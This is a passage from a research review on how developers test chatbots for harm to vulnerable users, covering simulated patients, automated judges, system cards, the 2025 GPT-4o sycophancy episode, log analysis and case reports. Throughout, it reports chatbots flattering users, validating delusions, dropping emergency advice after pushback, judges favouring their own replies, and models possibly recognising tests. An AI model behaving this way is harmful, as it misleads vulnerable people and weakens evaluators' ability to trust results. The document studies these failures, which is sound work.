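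Real users may reveal enough about themselves for the assistant to adapt. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding up to five facts about the user to each question. The score for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about a point below the score the judge gave without seeing the profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals thought most relevant and the facts that users said they would mention, and the two lists largely overlapped.

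The team did not check the judge's scores against those of human experts. The judge may give lower scores when a profile mentions debt and illness, whatever the reply. A tester could check this by including replies that an expert had written for that particular person. If those also scored 3, the low scores would reflect the profile rather than the advice.

### Simulated patients in longer conversations

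Some failures appear only when the user pushes back. *SIM-UT* (2026) studied chatbots that advise people on how urgently they need medical care. One chatbot correctly told a simulated user to seek emergency help, but withdrew that advice when the user played the symptom down without adding any new medical information. A test that ended after the first reply would have missed this failure.

The most detailed study of this kind is *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026). It created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from the conversation, such as agreement with a belief, reassurance, closeness to the chatbot or help with a risky plan. Each simulated user had three conversations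 with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to stay in character and try to provoke an unsafe reply. A conversation ended when the chatbot gave an unsafe reply or after ten exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each conversation from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

Chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had obsessive–compulsive disorder. The chatbots did significantly better with psychologically healthy simulated users who made the same kinds of request. What the user wanted also affected the chatbots' behaviour, and the effect differed by condition. Users with obsessive–compulsive disorder mostly got safe replies, but not when they sought closeness to the chatbot or help with a risky plan. A developer that averaged over all the conversations for one diagnosis could miss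 these differences.

Replies tended to become more worrying as a conversation went on, especially when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. To find out whether one bad reply led to others, the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in each of about 500 conversations with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's replies over the next five exchanges scored about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale than in the original version. The effect was small but showed no clear sign of fading.

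Scores varied widely among the nine chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest (best) average, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, while Grok 4 had the highest. Because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also played the users, the team repeated its test with GPT-5 as both user and judge. Claude's score rose to 1.9, which was still the lowest but shows how much a score can depend on which model plays the user and judge. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. All nine have since had successors, so the ranking is out of date.

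The researchers describe their results as a minimum level of risk, because 30 profiles can't cover everything that might go wrong. But their simulated users were trying to make the chatbots fail, so the average real user with depression may well get safer replies. The scores are better suited to comparing chatbots, or versions of one chatbot, than to estimating how many people a chatbot harms.

*DelusionEval* (2026) uses real transcripts from users who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, from using a chatbot. It gives the model under test up to 20 messages of the original conversation and records its reply at each of the user's turns. The delusions and the way people express them are therefore authentic. But the user's next message responds to the original chatbot, so the test can't show whether a better reply would have changed the conversation. It also covers only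 people who recognised the harm and shared their transcripts.

### What developers report in system cards

OpenAI introduced separate tests for mental health and for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, in an addendum to its GPT-5 system card, the document that describes the model and its safety tests. A language model grades the replies by whether they break OpenAI's policies.

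OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes conversations about self-harm in which no single message reveals the danger. It also reports separate tests for users under 18 in six areas, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, and GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. Separating users by age matters because the model has stricter rules for teenagers. The other results in that part of the card are grouped by topic rather than by kind of user, so a score for conversations about self-harm doesn't show whether the model does worse with users who are also psychotic or isolated.

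Anthropic's published results are also mostly organised by topic or type of request. Anthropic sorts its test messages about suicide and self-harm into clearly concerning, harmless and ambiguous ones. On single messages that involved clear risk, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 97.2% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 98.6%. In longer conversations, the figures were 56% and 86%. The two models looked almost equally safe on single messages, which is a good reason to distrust such tests for any behaviour that builds up gradually.

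Newer models aren't always better. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were worse in some respects than earlier models at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It largely fixed this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the models receive in Anthropic's own app. People who use the same models through another company's product don't get those instructions. Anthropic reported mixed results for Mythos 5.1 across a set of tests that included user wellbeing, and found Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8.

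Google has tested manipulation on 10,101 real people in the US, the UK and India. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which expands on results from the Gemini 3 Pro model card, measures both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people change their beliefs and decisions about public policy, finance and health. Jiang and colleagues note that how often the model used these tactics did not reliably predict whether people changed. So in any test where a judge only reads the replies, the version of an assistant that looks more manipulative may not be the one that affects people more.

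System cards also describe difficult cases rather than typical use. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.1 card that its pre-release tests are close to a worst case, and usually consist of very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. It uses live traffic to estimate how common a problem is. We therefore can't calculate how many fewer users are harmed from a drop in the failure rate on the pre-release tests.

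### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 doctors to rate the realism of exchanges from the study's conversations. The doctors judged 44% of the user messages genuine in tone, another 36% broadly plausible, and only 1% clearly artificial. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test with simulated teenagers, had four clinicians compare conversations from candidate simulators to see which sounded more like a teenager.

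These checks show that the messages sound right, but not that the simulated users behave as real people would. A real user might close the app after a cold reply, call a friend or come back at three in the morning. The doctors saw one exchange at a time, so they couldn't judge whether a person with mania would have continued that way for ten exchanges. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist.

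Simulated conversations are also short. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tried conversations of 10 to 30 turns, found that most had settled into a pattern by about the 15th, and used 20. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every day for months doesn't run out of things to say in this way, because new things keep happening to them. In the warmth trial, attachment was still growing after four weeks, which a 20-turn simulation could not have shown.

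Giving the simulated user a depression questionnaire before and after the conversation wouldn't solve the problem, because the answers would be the language model's predictions of how such a person would react. If those predictions reflected the common assumption that sympathy always helps, the scores would improve after every sympathetic reply, including those that would make a real person worse. An emotional debriefing, for example, might have passed such a test easily.

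A large number of conversations can also give a false sense of precision. A developer could easily run 3,830 simulated conversations per version, the number of people required in the earlier power calculation. But if those conversations came from 30 profiles, each invented person would be tested about 128 times. More runs would make the result for those 30 more precise without showing whether it applied to anyone else.

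The assistant may also recognise the test and behave better than usual. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognised that it was being audited, but OpenAI lists awareness of being tested as a limitation of its alignment evaluations for GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model.

### Do clinicians agree with automated judges?

The same 27 doctors rated how harmful the chatbots' replies were. The correlation between a doctor's ratings and the automated judge's was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two doctors. The judge's ratings therefore predicted a doctor's ratings about as well as another doctor's did.

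One doctor's opinion isn't a very reliable standard, however. The study estimated the reliability of a single rating at 0.31, on a scale where 1 means that doctors always agree. By the standard formula for averaging, five doctors per reply would raise this to about 0.69, but most replies in the study were rated by only one. Platformer reports that OpenAI's own panel of physicians and psychologists also disagreed as much as 29% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

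Agreement was better for whole conversations. A psychiatrist who scored a third of them largely agreed with the judge (0.73 on a similar scale), but this psychiatrist was also the study's lead author and had helped to write the simulated users. Two automated judges from different companies agreed even more closely, with a correlation of 0.91. Both may be accurate, or they may have learned similar ideas about good replies from similar text. Judges can also be partial. When four of the tested chatbots acted as judges, they rated their own replies as less concerning than the other judges did.

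Automated judges can probably catch a reply that praises a suicide plan. They are less reliable in the cases that matter most here, where a kind and reasonable reply is bad for a particular person, because doctors also disagree about many of those cases.

### Vulnerabilities that nobody wrote down

Every test with simulated users starts from a list of harms or vulnerabilities to test. OpenAI describes first mapping types of potential harm and then measuring them with tests, real conversations and user research. Weilnhammer and colleagues chose five vulnerabilities, which don't include the bereavements, debts and court cases that Sharma and colleagues found among vulnerable users of Claude.

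Jiang and colleagues trained models to recognise replies that exploited a customer's situation. Given only the reply, these detectors were right 79% of the time, while general-purpose models without this training averaged at most 62%. The detectors also worked well on assistants they hadn't been trained on, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

A developer can easily lengthen the list by asking a language model for a thousand more profiles, or by combining conditions, life events and requests at random. This would help with combinations that testers had overlooked, such as grief with insomnia, but less with a vulnerability that clinicians haven't described yet, because the language model was trained on the same literature that clinicians read.

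## Evidence from deployed assistants: release tests, ratings and conversation logs

Real users bring an assistant problems that no tester thought to simulate. Release tests, ratings and conversation logs cover far more of these users than any trial, so a developer can search them for signs of harm. But they record only what people typed and clicked, so the developer has to infer how those people were doing.

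### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later wrote that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

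Before release, the updated model generally did well on automated evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the safety checks that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results than to the testers' impressions, and released the model.

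The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about a day.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the internal debate, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had run A/B tests on a handful of candidate versions. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. OpenAI said hands-on testing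 had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

Users in the A/B test liked HH, but complaints began as soon as it was released to everyone. The size of the test may be part of the reason. Suppose one user in 10,000 dislikes flattery enough to complain in public. A test on 100,000 people would produce about ten complaints, which are easy to overlook, while a release to 500 million would produce 50,000.

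The episode shows that a full set of release tests can miss a harmful behaviour. OpenAI's account doesn't establish whether the update harmed a particular subgroup, because it gives only overall results from the A/B test and no estimate of the update's effect on anyone's welfare.

The complaints came from people who noticed the flattery and disliked it, since anyone who believed it had little reason to complain. In March, before the update, OpenAI's leaders had received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than anyone they knew and was revealing deep truths about the universe. The company's chief strategy officer said these emails first alerted it to the new behaviour. The senders were delighted and would presumably have given ChatGPT excellent ratings.

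GG, the version that OpenAI restored, wasn't a safe baseline either. It dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the updates that chief executive Sam Altman called too sycophantic. If the control group in the A/B test was using GG, as seems likely, the test compared two sycophantic models and could have revealed only the harm that HH added.

At the time, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. The company wasn't searching conversations for signs of distress. Its researchers had built automated classifiers for emotional dependence, but its work on emotional reliance was not part of the release process.

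### How Anthropic searched 1.5 million conversations

Staff can't read millions of private conversations, and most users wouldn't want them to. In privacy-preserving log analysis, a language model reads and labels each conversation instead, and researchers see only totals and summaries of large groups of conversations. Sharma and colleagues used one such tool, Clio, to analyse about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025.

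They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, which covers three ways a conversation can go wrong for the user. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort this person's beliefs by leading them to think the forest is only scrubland. It could distort their value judgements by pressing them to put the economy above conservation when they don't hold that view. Or it could distort their actions by drafting a public comment for them that doesn't reflect their position.

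A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values or what they did next, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion, on a four-point scale from none to severe. The potential for distorted beliefs is severe if, for instance, Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. The potential for distorted actions is severe if the user hands Claude many decisions in several areas of life.

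A small model first filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as those about coding help, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded these for each kind of distortion and for four "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely. Anthropic reports severe cases as a share of all the conversations.

| What the model graded | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Potential for distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 |
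| Potential for distorted value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential for distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| Amplifying factor: vulnerability | 1 in 300 |
| Amplifying factor: attachment to Claude | 1 in 1,200 |
| Amplifying factor: reliance on Claude | 1 in 2,500 |
| Amplifying factor: treating Claude as an authority | 1 in 3,900 |

Mild cases of each kind of distortion were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Roughly 8 to 10% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. The overall rate is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone who uses Claude mainly to talk about a marriage.

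Potential for distortion was also more common when the user seemed more vulnerable. This fits the idea that vulnerable users are at greater risk, but the same model graded vulnerability and potential for distortion from the same transcript. The same pattern would appear if the model tended to rate potential for distortion higher whenever a user was in distress.

The user appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in the sample) and to have acted against their own values in 0.018% (about 270). Some users in the first group ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of what they now believed. In the second group, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then felt that the words weren't theirs. Sharma and colleagues think both figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice may never go back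 to tell the assistant.

### How users rated these conversations

The researchers applied the same grading to 563,612 conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether the distortion concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. It was also above average for apparent false beliefs, but well below average for actions that users seemed to regret.

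The low ratings in the last group partly reflect how the researchers found those conversations. They looked for signs such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", so they selected users who were already unhappy. A user who sent a message drafted by Claude, lost a friend over it and never mentioned it again would not be in the group. The result shows that people who express regret also tend to give a thumbs down, but it doesn't show that ratings fall whenever advice does harm.

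The high ratings for false beliefs may be inflated. Signs that a user had adopted a belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and people who say this are likely to be pleased with the conversation. Ratings were also well below average when users had apparently made value judgements that weren't their own, but this finding is the least reliable because the researchers found no clear examples of such cases while developing that part of the grading.

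The finding about potential is less circular because it depends more on what Claude wrote. It also held within every topic, so it isn't just a result of people giving a thumbs down to faulty code. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply, and people who look for agreement may rate any reply generously. If the replies themselves caused the higher ratings, training on thumbs up would reward the replies most likely to mislead people.

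### A reward model's choice of replies

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would discourage such replies. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited a distorting reply, such as one in which a user asks the assistant to confirm a suspicion. They kept the 360 that most often drew distorting replies from a model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each under normal conditions.

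The team used best-of-N sampling, which generates N replies and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N gives the reward model's scoring more influence on the result. If it scored distorting replies lower than others, their share should fall as N rises. The share barely changed in either direction, although Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Relying on user ratings alone would probably have increased the share, so the reward model was an improvement on them, but it wouldn't have corrected the behaviour.

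Replies that counted as distorting were not always bad for the user. In one published example, a tired user who has a deadline and hasn't eaten by 1pm asks Claude to "just decide for me". The reply that the grader marked as distorting firmly tells them to eat something and then work for 45 minutes. The other reply gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows their own situation best. Many people in that state would be better off with the first reply. The researchers also found that their grader sometimes gave different verdicts on replies that had no apparent difference.

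### Emotional use among ChatGPT's heaviest users

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether the worrying ones came from many people or a few. Phang and colleagues linked conversations to internal user identifiers, which let them make that distinction. They ran 25 automated classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, looking for signs such as loneliness, dependence and the use of pet names, and stored only the resulting labels.

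The study focused on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Anyone among its top 1,000 users on a given day joined the group of power users, which was compared with a random sample of voice users. Power users showed more emotional signs on every classifier, and more than twice as many on some.

The differences among the power users were more striking. In a group of about 6,000 who mostly spoke English, most people showed a given sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations. It appeared regularly in the top tenth, and in more than half of conversations for a few people. An average doesn't show how signs are distributed across users. If 5% of conversations contain signs of dependence, every user may have one such conversation in 20, or a tenth of users may have them half the time while the rest have none. The second pattern is much more worrying for the affected users and much easier to act on.

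The team also tracked how each power user changed over the roughly three-month study. Most showed no change or a decline in emotional signs, while a small number showed an increase. The decline isn't very reassuring, because people who join a study on one of their heaviest days of use will often return to their usual habits afterwards. The researchers lacked the information to tell whether the model or something in the users' lives caused the increases.

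### How many ChatGPT users show signs of distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many people show signs of serious distress in a given week. The figures in the table come from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), except for the last column, which applies them to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number of people |
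|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. For suicide, the share of messages includes vaguer signs that the share of users excludes.

These are estimates of how many people seem to be in trouble, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have had the same crisis without it, and some may have got help because of it. The estimates also leave out vulnerable people who show no signs in that week. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some mental health professionals think OpenAI may be understating the risk. According to these professionals, people prone to delusional thinking are among the most vulnerable to constant validation and may make up 5 to 15% of the population.

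OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new estimates of distress. If the shares had stayed the same, about 630,000 people a week would have shown signs of psychosis or mania. The shares may well have changed, since both the models and their users had changed.

### Why most alarms about rare problems are false

All of these studies depend on automated classifiers, and even a good classifier is usually wrong when it flags something very rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 shows real signs of a crisis. A classifier flags 90% of these conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99% of the others unflagged (its specificity). The table shows the results for 100,000 conversations.

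| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real signs of a crisis | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No such signs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All conversations | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are correct, about 8%. OpenAI makes the same point about its own figures by comparing them with tests for rare diseases, and says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

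If a second classifier with the same accuracy checked the 1,089 flagged conversations, it would keep 81 of the real cases and about 10 of the false ones, so 89% of the remaining alarms would be correct. This works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes, and both might wrongly flag a novelist's suicide scene.

People could do the second check, but they are slow and the work is grim. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, the small group that reviews ChatGPT messages can't keep up with the disturbing content.

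False alarms also distort estimates of how common a problem is. In the example, the classifier flags 1.09% of conversations, about 11 times the true rate. A developer can correct for this, but needs to know the classifier's accuracy very precisely. If the developer believes the specificity is 99% and it is really 98.9%, the corrected estimate will be 0.21%, about double the true rate of 0.1%.

Anthropic's classifiers were probably not that accurate. To check them, a person assigned 350 grades, scoring 50 conversations on all seven measures. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The researchers deliberately included many severe cases, so the check is a poor measure of how often the model raises false alarms in ordinary traffic.

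Opus 4.5 found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1,140 of the 110,233 conversations that reached it. If it wrongly gave that grade to just 0.5% of the conversations, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. The first, smaller model had also wrongly set aside about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of any kind, so some cases never reached Opus 4.5.

Heavy users are more likely to be flagged by mistake at least once. With a specificity of 99% and independent errors, a person who has 100 ordinary conversations has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with about 5% for someone who has five. A developer that counted every user with at least one flag would conclude that heavy users are in more distress, even if they were not. Phang and colleagues avoided this by measuring the share of each person's conversations that raised a flag. Long conversations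 cause a similar bias, because each extra message is another chance for a mistake, and the researchers adjusted for that separately.

### Change after an update

Logs are most informative about the assistant's own behaviour. After an update in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that replies that broke its guidelines had become 65% less common in conversations about severe mental health symptoms and in those about suicide, and 80% less common in those involving emotional reliance. The new model wrote the new replies, so it is the obvious explanation for such a large change, although users may also have started to write differently. The figures don't show whether users felt better as a result.

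Changes among users are much harder to explain. In the ratings data, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before, but the new models alone probably don't explain the increase, because it continued for months and their effect should have appeared more or less at once.

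The researchers list several other explanations. More of the rated conversations were about personal topics, though this can't fully explain the increase because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to talk about their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings. As the models made fewer basic mistakes, users would also have had fewer ordinary failures to report, so worrying conversations would have made up a larger share of the reports.

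The team also compared each topic's monthly popularity with its monthly rate of potential distortion. For mental health the correlation was 0.92. Both had been rising for much of the 14 months, which would produce a strong correlation even if people weren't drawn to potentially distorting conversations. Sharma and colleagues don't treat the correlation as proof of what users prefer.

A change in who uses the assistant can look like a change in how users are doing. Suppose 5% of isolated users and 0.1% of everyone else show signs of dependence in a given week. If isolated people make up 2% of users, the overall rate is about 0.2%. If a warmer version attracts more isolated people, until they make up 3% of users, the rate rises to about 0.25%, an increase of a quarter, although no one has become more dependent. Conversely, the rate will fall if an update drives away the people it hurts most.

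Following the same users before and after an update partly solves this problem. It doesn't account for users who leave, or for events that coincide with the update, such as exams, holidays or alarming news.

Simple comparisons of conversation logs can mislead developers about a feature's effects. In Phang and colleagues' early sample of about 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial that OpenAI ran with MIT, which assigned voice at random, emotional signs in the assistant's messages were more common with text. The trial used set tasks and different instructions for the voice models, so the two comparisons aren't equivalent. Still, much of the difference in the logs probably came from who chose voice and what they wanted to talk about.

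A developer can avoid these problems by applying its classifiers to both groups in an A/B test. If 0.15% of users show signs of emotional attachment with the old version, an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.18% would require about 287,000 users per group, which is a small test for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

The classifier must also work equally well on both versions. Suppose a new version writes in a more emotional style, which raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.1%. In the earlier example, the share of flagged conversations would rise from 1.09% to 1.19%. If the number of real crises had doubled instead, the share would have risen to 1.18%, so the developer would need to check a sample of the alarms to tell which had happened.

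A warmer assistant may lead people to talk about distress they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Even with a perfect classifier, the new version's logs would then contain more conversations about suicide, though some of those users might be better off for having spoken. A colder assistant could make the logs look healthier only because people had stopped confiding in it.

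## Surveys, case reports and clinical records

A user who is losing sleep or friends may never tell the assistant. Surveys, case reports and clinical records draw on questionnaires, relatives and doctors, so they can reveal harm to people who rate the assistant highly or never rate it. Most of these sources lack a proper comparison group, so they are better for identifying what kinds of harm to look for than for establishing how common a harm is or what caused it.

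### Surveys of companion users

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. Their statistical model explained about half of the variation in loneliness, but the amount of chatbot use accounted for very little of that. Session length was weakly correlated with loneliness (r = 0.10, or about 1% of the variation) and did not significantly predict it once the model included other characteristics. The strongest predictors were neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distressed) and having few friends and relatives. Problematic use, such as losing control of the habit or feeling bad without the chatbot, was a weaker predictor.

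The team also sorted users into seven types, two of which scored high on problematic use. "Fulfilled dependent users" (18% of the sample) were less lonely than average and said chatbots had improved their dealings with other people. "Lonely moderate users" (14%) were very lonely and preferred chatbots to people. A developer that treated compulsive use as a sign of harm would flag both types.

Liu and colleagues conclude that similar patterns of use can lead to very different outcomes, but a single survey can't show what the use led to. The lonely users may have been just as lonely before they started using a chatbot. Loneliness was also one of the characteristics used to sort people into types, so the types were bound to differ in it. The types also overlap. On a scale from −1 to 1 of how much closer people were to their own type than to the nearest other one, the average was −0.04. Another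 sample might well produce different types.

The Character.AI survey in *The Rise of AI Companions* found higher well-being among people who used chatbots more intensively, but lower well-being among those who used them mainly for companionship. The link between companionship use and lower well-being was stronger among people who used the chatbot intensively or confided in it a lot. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot, though 51% described it in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". A developer that identified companion users by asking for their main reason would miss most of them.

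People with fewer social ties were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot and had lower well-being. But the researchers found no evidence that companion use changed the link between few ties and low well-being. Stanford went further in its publicity, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, writing that people with few ties "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots". The researchers had surveyed each person only once, so they couldn't know whether anyone had become lonelier.

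### Does loneliness come before or after chatbot use?

These associations could arise solely because lonely people are more likely to use chatbots. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and 30% of lonely people use a companion chatbot, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then 60 of the 140 users are lonely (43%), as are 140 of the 860 non-users (16%), even if the chatbot has had no effect on anyone. If using it then stopped 15 of the 60 lonely users from feeling lonely, a one-off survey would still show that 32% of users were lonely, about twice the rate among non-users, which could be mistaken for evidence of harm.

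Repeated surveys can show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated afterwards. The second finding relied on a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

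Hedrih (2026) explains in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that the survey also asked about events such as breakups and moving house. That helps rule out some other causes, but a slow change such as worsening depression could still increase both isolation and chatbot use. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

In *Living with AI Companions*, the Stanford team (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. People who were still heavy users at that point had slightly lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. However, the team measured later use, time with others and later well-being in the same survey, so unhappiness during the year could have led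 people to use the chatbot heavily. The estimated indirect effect of early use on later well-being, through continued use, was only −0.03 standard deviations.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 3,843 adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The evidence is therefore fairly consistent that lonely or distressed people turn to chatbots, but whether chatbots appear to make them lonelier depends on the measure. The randomised trials described earlier mostly found no clear average effect on loneliness.

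### Published cases of delusion and suicide

A survey of a few hundred people will usually miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000, but a doctor can describe such a harm from a single patient. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports the case of a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and strange behaviour. She had delusions of grandeur and heard voices. Her parents found thousands of messages between her and a chatbot, beginning three months earlier. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers.

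The chat log shows that the conversations began well before she reached hospital and that some replies resembled her delusions, but it can't show that she would have stayed well without the chatbot. She had a slight fever and a fast heartbeat, so doctors looked for physical causes. Severe lack of sleep can also cause psychotic symptoms.

In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several factors in the patient's decline, but not the main cause. A developer should still care about such a case, because an assistant that prolongs or worsens an episode does harm even if drugs started it.

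*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, points out that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis. Case reports can suggest how a chatbot might worsen psychosis, for example by agreeing with a delusion until the person becomes certain of it, but they can't establish that this happened. People with delusions also look for agreement, so frequent agreement in a chat log may be partly a result of the illness.

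Newspapers have reported many more cases than doctors have. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with enough detail, 35 reported a suicide, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one cited medical or police documents. These figures count articles, so a widely covered death is counted several times. They also reflect what editors consider news, and can't show what share of harmed users die.

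A suicide after heavy chatbot use also does not show that the chatbot contributed. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users died by suicide at roughly the world average rate, about 9 per 100,000 a year, about 81,000 would die each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Some of them would have talked to it shortly before they died. The content of a conversation can make it more or less plausible that the chatbot contributed to a particular death, but the number of cases is weak evidence of how much risk it adds.

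Even counting published cases is difficult. For example, the table of cases in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists an expert commentary as case 21 and a literature review as case 22.

### Reports from users and their families

The Human Line Project, a support group, collects accounts of harm through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these accounts, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. About a third of all the accounts mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, and 6% mentioned a psychotic disorder.

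Families noticed things that users often didn't report. Loss of insight, where the person no longer recognised they were unwell, appeared in 60% of the second-hand accounts and 22% of the first-hand ones. Someone without insight may be delighted with the assistant, so a relative may be the only one to complain. Families may also report more severe or more obvious cases, which could explain part of the gap.

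Most of the 86 accounts that dated the start of the harm placed it between April and September 2025. The overly agreeable GPT-4o update came out in April 2025, but ChatGPT also gained a memory of earlier chats that month, and more people were using chatbots. The form opened in August 2025, which would also favour recent events. Morrin and colleagues treat the accounts as an early warning, not evidence of cause or frequency.

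### Searching psychiatric records

Clinical records include patients who would never fill in such a form. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a study by a Danish team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard. The team searched 10.7 million notes on 53,974 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings that ChatGPT had suggested. The search found 181 notes on 126 patients, and two researchers read each note to judge whether chatbot use might have contributed to the patient's symptoms.

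They identified possible harm in 38 patients, most often delusions (11), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). They also recorded helpful use, with 32 patients using chatbots in ways that might benefit their mental health, such as for company or to learn about their condition, and 20 using them for practical tasks.

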